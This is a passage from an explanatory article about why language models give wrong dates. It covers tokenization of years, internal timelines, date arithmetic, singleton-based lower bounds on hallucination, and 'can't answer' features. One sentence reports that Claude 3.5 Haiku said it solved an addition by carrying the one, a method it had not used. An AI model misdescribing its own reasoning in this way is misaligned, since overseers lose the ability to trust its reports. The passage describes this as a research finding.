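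The position of a month therefore comes from many small associations across the vocabulary, which broadly fits the view that facts are sums of shared contributions. However, this result is about the meanings of month names, and it doesn't show that a model assembles Lovelace's birthday in the same way.

### A person's place on the scale

The evidence about birth years is more direct. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B when 1,000 well-known people were born and examined the vector at the last token of each name. Each vector had 5,120 entries, but seven directions together accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the years the model gave.

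They also changed the vector to see whether the answer would change. The model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As they pushed Popper's vector further along a birth-year direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968. The answers did not always change smoothly. When they pushed the other way along a different direction, the model answered 1887, 1882, 1883, 1619 and then 1888.

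On the storage view, early layers add facts about a person to the vector at the name. These results suggest that these facts include a position in time. A model could then place someone in roughly the right period without having the exact year.

### How a year splits into tokens

To state a year, the model must turn this information into tokens. Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a single token for every number from 0 to 999, according to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024). Such models typically split 2002 into "200" and "2", so they output the decade before the last digit. Others, such as Gemma, use a separate token for each digit.

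The split can change the answer. Suppose one specific association points to 1815 as someone's birth year, vaguer evidence points to the 1820s, and the model assigns the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Birth year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1815 | 0.30 |
| All other years in the 1810s together | 0.10 |
| Each year from 1820 to 1829 | 0.06 |

If each year were one token, taking the most probable token would give 1815. With three-digit tokens, the model must first choose between "181", with a total probability of 0.40, and "182", with 0.60. Taking the more probable token, "182", rules out 1815. The model then completes a year that was only a fifth as probable as 1815.

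Splitting can also make it harder for a model to read a date in its prompt. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) tested this with 6,500 examples, including questions about events on a given date or whether two differently written dates were the same, and calculations such as finding the date 10,000 days before another. The paper also scored how far each model's tokens departed from a clean division into year, month and day. For example, Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into "102", "716" and "06", so the first token contains the month and part of the day, and the second contains the rest of the day and part of the year.

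Accuracy on uncommon dates was up to 10 percentage points lower when the dates were split more heavily. Across six models and four periods, the correlation between splitting and accuracy was −0.61. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.5 percent on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 61.7 percent on dates before 2000. But older dates may also be harder because they are rarer in training text, and the correlation cannot separate the two causes. Comparing formats gives somewhat stronger evidence because the dates stay the same. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2 percent when slashes separated the day, month and year, but 61.2 percent when the digits ran together.

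Later layers can recombine the pieces of a date. Bhatia and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of four Qwen2.5 models to detect whether two dates written differently were the same. They looked for the first layer at which a classifier reached 80 percent accuracy.

| Model size (weights) | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Layer 12 | Never |
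| 1.5 billion | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
| 3 billion | Layer 8 | Layer 21 |
| 7 billion | Layer 4 | Layer 17 |

The two larger models reassembled the pieces of older dates much sooner than those of recent dates, which is surprising if familiarity makes dates easier to process. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the way the models split the "20" at the start of recent years, but they did not test that explanation separately. A classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

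### Numbers as separate digits

Even when a number is a single token, models seem to represent its digits separately. Levy and Geva trained classifiers to read numbers up to 2,000 from the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B. Classifiers that read one digit at a time got every digit right 91 percent of the time, while one that read the whole number at once was right less than 1 percent of the time.

The model's mistakes fitted this pattern. When it added several numbers, about 80 percent of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, and often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

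Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number as separate digits protects it against small errors. If a model represented 120 only by its size, an error of 1 percent could turn it into 121, but the same error would be too small to change any single digit. When a digit does change, however, the result may be far from the right number.

Karkada and colleagues saw a related effect in Gemma 2 2B, which reads years one digit at a time. Its internal vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because these years share their last two digits. Heinzerling and Inui found their smooth scale in the vector at a person's name, while Levy and Geva examined the vector at a number. These findings are compatible, since a model could use a scale at names and digits at numbers.

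### Dates that a model calculates

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, also handles size and digits separately when it adds. To work out 36 + 59, one path through the model adds a number near 36 to one near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. Another path matches a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The second path amounts to a memorised table for adding single digits, so this calculation includes a lookup. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

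The same table helps the model calculate a date. One of the texts that activate the 6-plus-9 feature is a reference to an article in the journal *Polymer*, which gives the volume number, 36, just before the year. The journal began in 1960 and has a volume number for each year, so one can find the year by adding the volume number to 1959:

1959 + 36 = 1995

The model predicts 1995 by combining features it uses for ordinary addition with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. Replacing the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changes the prediction to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model therefore did not simply recall the year as part of a memorised reference.

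In this case the model does calculate the date, but the calculation depends on a stored date. The volume number would be of little use without information about when *Polymer* began. The method would also give the wrong year for a journal that had published two volumes in one year, and the mistake would not be visible in the sum.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It doesn't move halfway round the circle, as the small network in the first section did when it added angles. When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model usually produced the number they expected or that number plus 100, and it never produced a month.

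The model used the same 28 neurons in one layer to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. It correctly answered 82 percent of questions about intervals of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. Even when it gave the wrong month, the researchers could often recover the correct sum from its internal state. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could add 20 to 10 to get 30 but then fail to convert 30 to June. Finding that the model represents months in a circle was therefore not enough to show how it calculates with them.

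Simple year arithmetic is no longer a likely source of wrong dates. In *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), Tan, Ng and Bing asked models which year came a given number of years before or after another. T5, an older model, missed by 20.6 years on average, but ChatGPT was already right 99.6 percent of the time. Connecting an event or a person to the right year is harder.

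### Whether a fact was true at a given time

Many facts are true only for a certain period. A database can store the first and last day of Barack Obama's presidency and check whether a date falls between them. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) introduces TimeStress, a set of 521,000 statements about 2,003 well-known facts, to test whether language models can do something similar.

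Each statement combines a date, a question and an answer, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". The test compares the probability that a model gives to "Barack Obama" after a correct date, such as 2011, and after a wrong one, such as 1998. The model passes if the answer is more probable after the correct date. Each fact has an average of 11 correct dates and 74 wrong ones, given as years, months or exact days.

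The researchers tested 18 models with public weights, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. The best five won between 72 and 83 percent of their comparisons. But the most robust model, a version of Gemma 2 27B, won every comparison for only 6 percent of the facts, or about 10 percent when the dates were whole years. Winning every comparison is a very strict standard, since a model with a 99 percent chance of winning each of 100 independent comparisons would win them all only 37 percent of the time. The low figure shows that the models were unreliable at the edges of what they had learned, not that they lacked information about when the other 94 percent of facts held.

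Accuracy also depended on how far a wrong date lay from the period in which the fact was true. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured this distance from the middle of the period and divided it by the period's length. Obama's presidency lasted eight years and its midpoint was in January 2013, so 1998 has a distance of about 1.8. On average, the answer was most probable for dates within the period, and its probability fell gradually for dates further away. We would expect this if models place facts on a timeline.

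Some mistakes were far from the edge of the period, although a smooth scale would produce mistakes only near it. Among facts for which a model preferred the correct date in at least 95 percent of comparisons, 28 percent of the wrong dates it preferred had a distance of 1 or more, and 9 percent had a distance of 3 or more. For Obama, a distance of 3 is a date around 1989 or 2037. These mistakes suggest that particular years also have their own associations, which can outweigh their position on the scale.

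The models also did not consistently apply what they had learned. If a fact was false throughout 1998, it was also false in May 1998. Yet when one of the five most robust models got every comparison right for a fact at one level of precision, such as whole years, it got at least one wrong at another level 38 percent of the time. A database that compares dates with a stored start and end would not have this problem.

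A scale should also make it easy to tell which of two events came first. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if one event from Wikipedia happened before another. GPT-4 was right 86.6 percent of the time for events a century apart, but Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing. Yet when asked directly, Llama could give the exact year of about half the events. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had similar difficulty comparing birthdays without first writing them down.

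### What kinds of wrong date to expect

These mechanisms should produce different kinds of error. The table applies them to Lovelace's birth year, 1815.

| Possible cause | Expected error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly wrong position on the scale of years | A neighbouring year | 1814 or 1816 |
| One wrong digit, or a wrong choice of the first token | The wrong decade or century | 1825 or 1915 |
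| A correct first token followed by a wrong last digit | Another year in the same decade | 1818 |
| Too little information about the person | A common default date | A year that often follows similar words |

The cause of a mistake is seldom clear from that mistake alone. A model that says Ada Lovelace was born in 1816, instead of 1815, might have placed the year slightly too late on its internal scale, or it might have subtracted her age at death, 36, from 1852. The pattern across many mistakes is more informative. For example, if models often get one digit wrong and the rest right, errors of exactly 10 or 100 years should be more common than errors of 9 or 11.

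Wallat and colleagues measured how far models' dates were from the true ones. They took descriptions of events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia, removed any that mentioned a year, and asked six models for the dates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to give only the year and when they had to give the day, month and year.

| Model | Year | Full date |
|---|---|---|
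| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5 | 32.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4 | 36.0 |
| Command R+ | 75.5 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.0 | 56.3 |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap between years and full dates is to be expected if models can partly infer an event's year but not its day and month.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Wallat and colleagues also plotted the difference between each predicted year and the true one. Most predictions were fairly close, which is consistent with the model placing years on a scale with small errors in position. Many others were far off, the worst by more than 300 years. A wrong early digit or a default date could explain these large errors, but a small error in position could not. The plot combines errors from all these causes, so it does not show how often each occurs.

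In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), Google's Gemini extracted events from medieval texts, and its error in dating them fell from 6.7 years to 2.8 when the prompt included three examples. Because the model was given the texts, this result measures how well it interprets dates more than how well it recalls them.

Llama 3.1's wrong dates also tended to be too recent. Tan and colleagues had found a similar bias in older models, which were most often exactly right when the answer lay between 2000 and 2020. They suggested that this was because recent years appear more often in training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that this frequency also affects which year a model treats as the present. When a model has little information about an event, it is more likely to give a year that appears often in its training text.

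## Why rarely seen dates lead to errors

Many of the wrong dates in the previous section were for events that appear in training text, but users can also ask about dates the model never saw in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. When they asked three models for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001).

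They argue that fitting a model to text predictably produces errors like these, even if the text contains no mistakes. The argument extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". The latest version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*.

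### From judging statements to generating them

The argument links generating true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. In the judging task, half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false and picked at random. For example, "Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December" is true and "Ada Lovelace was born on 4 May" is false.

Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible false answers, and otherwise to reject it. Leaving out 29 February, there are 364 wrong birthdays for each person, so the cut-off is 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. If a model gives Lovelace's real birthday a probability of 99 percent and spreads the remaining 1 percent thinly over the other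 dates, the rule accepts the right date and rejects the others.

A model that makes mistakes as a judge also makes errors when it generates text. For example, if it accepts a false date, it must have given that date a probability above 1/364, so it will sometimes generate that date.

The link is less direct when the judge rejects a true date. Suppose the true statements that the judge rejects make up 20 percent of the source text. A model whose probabilities match the text overall will also put about 20 percent of its probability on answers below the cut-off. Each person has only one true date, which gets a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of that 20 percent must go to false dates.

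Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the bound that Kalai and colleagues prove:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ erroneous answers) − calibration term

The misclassification rate is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong. The bound doubles this rate because true statements make up only half of the judging task, so a judge that rejects 20 percent of them gets 10 percent of the whole task wrong.

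### The bound applied to birthdays

Suppose users ask about 100 people equally often. The training text contained the birthdays of 80 of them, and the model has learned these perfectly. The other 20 birthdays were not in the training text, but they do appear in the wider body of text it was drawn from. The table compares three ways the model could answer questions about those 20 people.

| Answer for the 20 unknown birthdays | 2 × misclassification rate | Calibration term | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
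|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally likely | 20% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Always "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | None | 0 |
| Always 1 January | 20% | About 20% | None | About 19.9% |

The misclassification rate is about the same in all three rows, because the model cannot identify the true dates of people it has never read about. The ratio of valid to wrong answers is also the same. Each person has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the bound subtracts 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio would be too large for the bound to guarantee any errors.

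The calibration term is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and how often those answers occur in the source text. In the second row, the model accepts "I don't know" for 20 people whose birthdays the source text always states, so the term is 20 percent. The model avoids errors only by departing from the source text, but the third row shows that a model can depart from it and still be wrong.

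Pretraining tends to keep the calibration term small. Suppose the answers that a model accepts make up 80 percent of the text, but the model gives them 90 percent of its probability. The average training penalty for this split is −0.8 × ln 0.9 − 0.2 × ln 0.1 = 0.54. Scaling the probabilities to 80 and 20 percent would lower the penalty to 0.50, so training pushes the model toward those values.

The bound therefore applies mainly to pretrained models. DeepSeek had already post-trained the model that gave the wrong birthday for Kalai, and post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

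### Counting facts that appear once

Applying this argument to real training text requires knowing how many birthdays are missing from it. Nobody can count them directly, but the number of birthdays that appear exactly once provides an estimate. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four are about Lovelace, four are about Turing, and the other two come from the obituaries of a teacher and a baker. Two of the ten statements are the only ones about their subject, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. (This is a share of statements. As a share of people, it would be two out of four.)

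If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it is about the teacher or the baker, whom none of the other nine mention. The chance that an eleventh statement from the same source concerns a new person should therefore also be roughly 20 percent. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, where N is the number of statements:

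error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration term

If the singleton rate is 20 percent and the calibration term is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a million statements is only about 8 percent, because the third term subtracts 12 percentage points. For a billion statements, the third term falls to half a point and the minimum rises to about 19 percent. This is the basis for their rule of thumb that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong.

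The guaranteed errors concern people who never appear in the training text. Singletons such as the teacher and the baker serve only to estimate how many people are missing, and the model may still get their birthdays right. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a person never appears in the training text, one could pick their correct birthday at random after training without changing the model, so training can't have favoured the right date.

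The supplement also describes a model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including the singletons, and guesses a date at random for everyone else. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no proof could show that every model must err much more often than that. Real models are likely to do worse, because many would forget a birthday they had seen only once, and users may ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them.

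### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The singleton bound applies only to what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, those that can't be worked out from other facts. Their example is that someone had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. By contrast, 572 < 120523 is a systematic fact. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

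Dates can be arbitrary or systematic. The day and month of a person's birth are arbitrary. The year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is systematic for a model that has learned how the journal numbered its early volumes, because it can calculate the year from the volume number. A person's birth year falls in between. If a name, a country and a profession narrow the year to 40 equally likely candidates, a guess has a 1 in 40 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 365 for the day and month.

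Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied unseen facts that partly follow patterns. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. When more of the training facts appeared only once, the models made more correct proposals that were not in their training data. The same tendency to go beyond the training text can therefore produce both discoveries and errors. How often a guess is right depends on how well patterns predict the fact, and they are almost no help in predicting the day and month of a birthday.

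Every country's capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero, and so is the lower bound on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Testing the effect of rare facts

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. ("Monofact" is another word for a singleton.) The first tests used very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it. They were trained on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

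Errors rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but the error rate was only about half the singleton rate. This is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less well calibrated as singletons became more common. The singleton rate alone can therefore overstate the minimum error rate, and the rule of thumb about 20 percent of birthdays holds only for a well-calibrated model.

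Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies that included birth dates. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster, generated fewer false statements and answered direct questions more accurately.

They also tried making a model less well calibrated on purpose. At a singleton rate of about 28 percent, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times each. The rate of false statements fell by about 40 percent. But in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased the rate of false statements, while repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

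The 40 percent reduction is also weak evidence of how the model would answer a question about a particular person. Miao and Kearns measured false statements in text the models wrote freely, and a model can improve on that measure by writing more often about the people whose biographies the researchers repeated. When they instead gave the model a name and asked it to complete the birthday, its accuracy stayed roughly where it was before the repetition began. With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly while the rate of false statements stayed high.

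Evidence from newer models is less clear-cut. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on matching phrases in hospital discharge notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts. A model can't work out a concept's code from its name, just as it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. When the researchers supplied the phrases, between 14 and 19 percent of the codes the models gave did not exist in the current US edition.

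The models invented codes slightly more often for rare concepts, as expected if rarity caused these errors, but the correlation between a concept's frequency and the errors was only −0.04. Frequency therefore accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation, which made it almost useless for predicting errors.

This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. The theory concerns how often the models' training text gives a concept and its code together. Born and colleagues instead counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge notes. Doctors write "hypertension" in their notes far more often than they write its code, so a concept can be common while its code is rare. The theory also sets a minimum only for the overall error rate and does not predict which individual answers will be wrong.

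Other studies described in earlier sections found a much stronger effect of frequency. For example, Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recalled encoded facts from popular Wikipedia pages much more often than those from little-viewed ones. Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text. Frequency probably matters a great deal, but outside researchers can't count how often a fact appeared in the training text of a model like GPT-5.2, so the singleton bound is hard to test on the most widely used models.

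### What remains of the database explanation

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound without assuming that the model is a transformer or that it predicts one word at a time. The version in Nature puts more emphasis on next-word prediction, but its proof still covers any system that assigns probabilities to statements, whether or not it does so by generating them word by word. The common explanation for a wrong date, that a language model is not a database, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

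The memorising model in the supplement works like a database that returns a random date when it has no entry for a person. It stores every birthday in the training text and retrieves each one perfectly. If 20 of 100 birthdays are missing, it gives a wrong date about 20 percent of the time. If a programmer changed it to return "(0 rows)" for missing entries, the errors would disappear, even though the stored records would be the same.

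Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it answer "I don't know" to everything else. This system avoids hallucinating because of how it responds when an entry is missing. Their argument therefore suggests that, in comparing language models with databases, the explicit "not found" result matters more than the separate record for each fact.

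Pretraining gives a model little reason to learn to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Adding that phrase to the training text would not solve the problem by itself, because people write it when they don't know a birthday themselves, whether or not the model does. A model that imitates them will learn how often people say this and about whom, but it won't learn to say it about the people missing from its own training text.

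Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that a model cannot avoid these errors just by being badly calibrated. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, with high probability some of those statements will be false, whatever the model's design. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. The false statements could still be very rare, because the result holds for any probability above zero. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums.

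A database avoids the problem by returning only what someone has entered. A language model that did the same could give a correct sum or a reasonable estimate of a birth year only if the answer was in its training text. The model should therefore go beyond that text for systematic facts but not for arbitrary ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may be able to learn this distinction.

The way a model stores facts matters more when the training text repeats them. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real publications usually appear in many places, such as library catalogues and their authors' websites. The singleton rate should therefore be low, so the bound cannot explain these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited memory may be one cause, and Kalai and colleagues observe that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built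 from the same text. If a model got Lovelace's birthday wrong, the cause would probably be similar, because so many pages give the date. Better storage would not help with a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text.

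## Why a wrong date is stated as confidently as a right one

A model is unlikely to give the right birthday for someone whose birthday was not in its training data, but it could still express uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai and did not hedge any of them.

### Three meanings of "confident"

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can express confidence. The table applies them to Kalai's birthday.

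| Meaning | How to check it | Kalai's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has a high probability | Read the model's probabilities, or ask the same question many times | Probably low, since three attempts gave three dates |
| The wording is assertive | See whether the model hedges or declines to answer | High, since it gave each date without hedging |
| The model reports high confidence | Ask it how sure it is, in words or as a percentage | Not tested |

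Three attempts are a small sample, but if the model had sampled from a distribution that gave any one date a probability of 90 percent, it would have produced three different dates less than 3 percent of the time.

The model's wording does not reflect how its probability is spread across possible dates, because it writes most of the sentence before it reaches the date. In "He was born on 3 July", the words "He was born on" are likely whatever the date is. The software then samples one date and discards the rest of the distribution. If "3" had a probability of 5 percent and "July" then had a probability of 12 percent, the whole date had a probability of only 0.6 percent. Lovelace's birthday might have a probability of 98 percent, but it would appear in the same form of sentence. Users normally see only the text, so they cannot tell the two cases apart unless the model has learned to use different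 words when it lacks a fact.

### A "can't answer" response that familiar names switch off

To word a guess differently from a known fact, a model needs an internal signal that it lacks the fact, like the "(0 rows)" a database returns when a query finds nothing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the question was written as an unfinished sentence, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When they asked it in the usual chat format, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

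The difference came from a group of features that represent being unable to answer. The chat format activates these features by default, and unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about a familiar person such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. The explanation is incomplete, because activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be large compared with the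 features' normal activity.

This signal can fail when the name is familiar but the detail is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, its answer was that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the features for known people and answers. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to name a Karpathy paper too.

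The signal therefore roughly reflects whether the model has information about a person, but not whether that information includes the date in question. It should work fairly well for the birthday of someone the model has never read about, but worse for an obscure date in the life of someone famous, such as the day Lovelace wrote a particular letter.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine",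 which are altered versions of familiar names.

Ferrando and colleagues found a feature for unknown items in the version of Gemma 2 2B that had only been pretrained. Increasing this feature in the chat version made it decline almost every test question, and removing the feature's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Post-training therefore probably connected an existing signal to declining, though the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

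When the researchers increased the same feature, it also interfered with recall: later attention heads gave less weight to the name, from which they would normally extract a fact about the person. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown item, it still leaned towards "yes". A model can therefore have a useful internal signal that its stated confidence barely reflects.

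### Reading correctness from internal states

A model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that could separate right answers from wrong ones. The best feature they found in Gemma 2B, a small chat model, had an AUROC of 73.2 percent, which is how often it correctly ranks a randomly chosen right answer against a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to mentions of undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

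Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama 3 8B, which completed 3,506 correctly. They then blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of each prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

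The researchers counted an error as associated with the subject if the prediction changed more than it did for the average right answer. For example, a model might say that Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu because Obama's name and Chicago often appear together. Other errors, such as giving Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, hardly depended on the name. About 16 percent of the errors were associated with the subject.

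The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

| Signal | Errors not associated with the subject | Errors associated with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Internal vector at the subject's name | 91 | 65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 92 | 58 |
| Internal vector at the last token | 93 | 69 |
| Probability of the answer | 86 | 49 |

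The probability the model assigned to its answer was a good guide to whether the answer was correct when the model had little to go on, but it was no better than chance for associated errors. In those cases, the model assigned a high probability to the wrong answer and also worded it confidently.

Training a model to decline had similar limits. After training on 1,000 errors that were not associated with the subject, the model declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5 percent of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33 percent of new questions of that kind. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14 percent of all answers about subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages but only 1 percent for those with the least-viewed.

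Some of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject's name more than a typical right answer did, so associated errors were likely to resemble right answers in that respect. But disrupting other parts of the model, which they had not used to sort the errors, also affected associated errors and right answers similarly.

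### When a more frequent association wins

A model may make an error by association even when it has the right fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions in which a model must choose between two similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, then a final fact that rules one out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

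Hu and colleagues tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, which chose the wrong scientist 2.5 to 37.2 percent of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very common association, such as the one between special relativity and Einstein, can outweigh the word "not".

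In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequency causes such errors. In their example, the model had to identify a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The right answer was Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton, perhaps because it associates Clapton more strongly with the label.

In a controlled test, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models further on facts about them. The people in each pair shared some facts, but the researchers varied how often the training text linked one of those facts to each person. The more unequal these frequencies were, the more the models later favoured the person linked to the fact more often. The effect was large in a Ministral 3 model, moderate in a Qwen2.5 model and small in a Llama 3.2 model.

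Right answers also depend on strong associations, so a strong association alone is not a sign of error. When Tong and colleagues neutralised a single keyword in a question, the model's preference between the two candidate answers shifted by about as much for right answers as for wrong ones. But pairs of keywords supported opposite answers somewhat more often in questions the model got wrong (19.3 percent of pairs) than in questions it got right (13.7 percent).

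One way to detect errors is to remove the most influential keyword from the question and ask again. The model often switched to the right answer if its first was wrong, and usually became unsure if its first was right. The method achieved an AUROC of 91 percent on questions about scientists for which the model could state the relevant facts. It compares the model's preference between two candidate answers, so it doesn't apply directly to an open question such as "When was Ada Lovelace born?"

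Neither study tested dates, but the same kind of competition seems possible. Lovelace is strongly associated with both 1815, the year she was born, and 1852, the year she died. If a model gave 1852 as her birth year, it would be recalling the year of her death, so we would expect its internal signals of recall to be strong.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied the point where one answer beats another in eight models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. In a substantial share of the wrong answers, they could detect the first token of the right answer in the middle layers, although a different token had the highest final score. When they raised the right token's support to the level typical of correct answers, it became the top choice in the majority of failures in most of the models.

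Most of the full answers were still wrong, because later tokens can go wrong too. If dates behave the same way, making a model start with "181" would not ensure that it continued with "5". The method is also hard to use for warning users, because Ruscio and Thompson had to know the right answer to look for it.

### What a memory of limited size accepts

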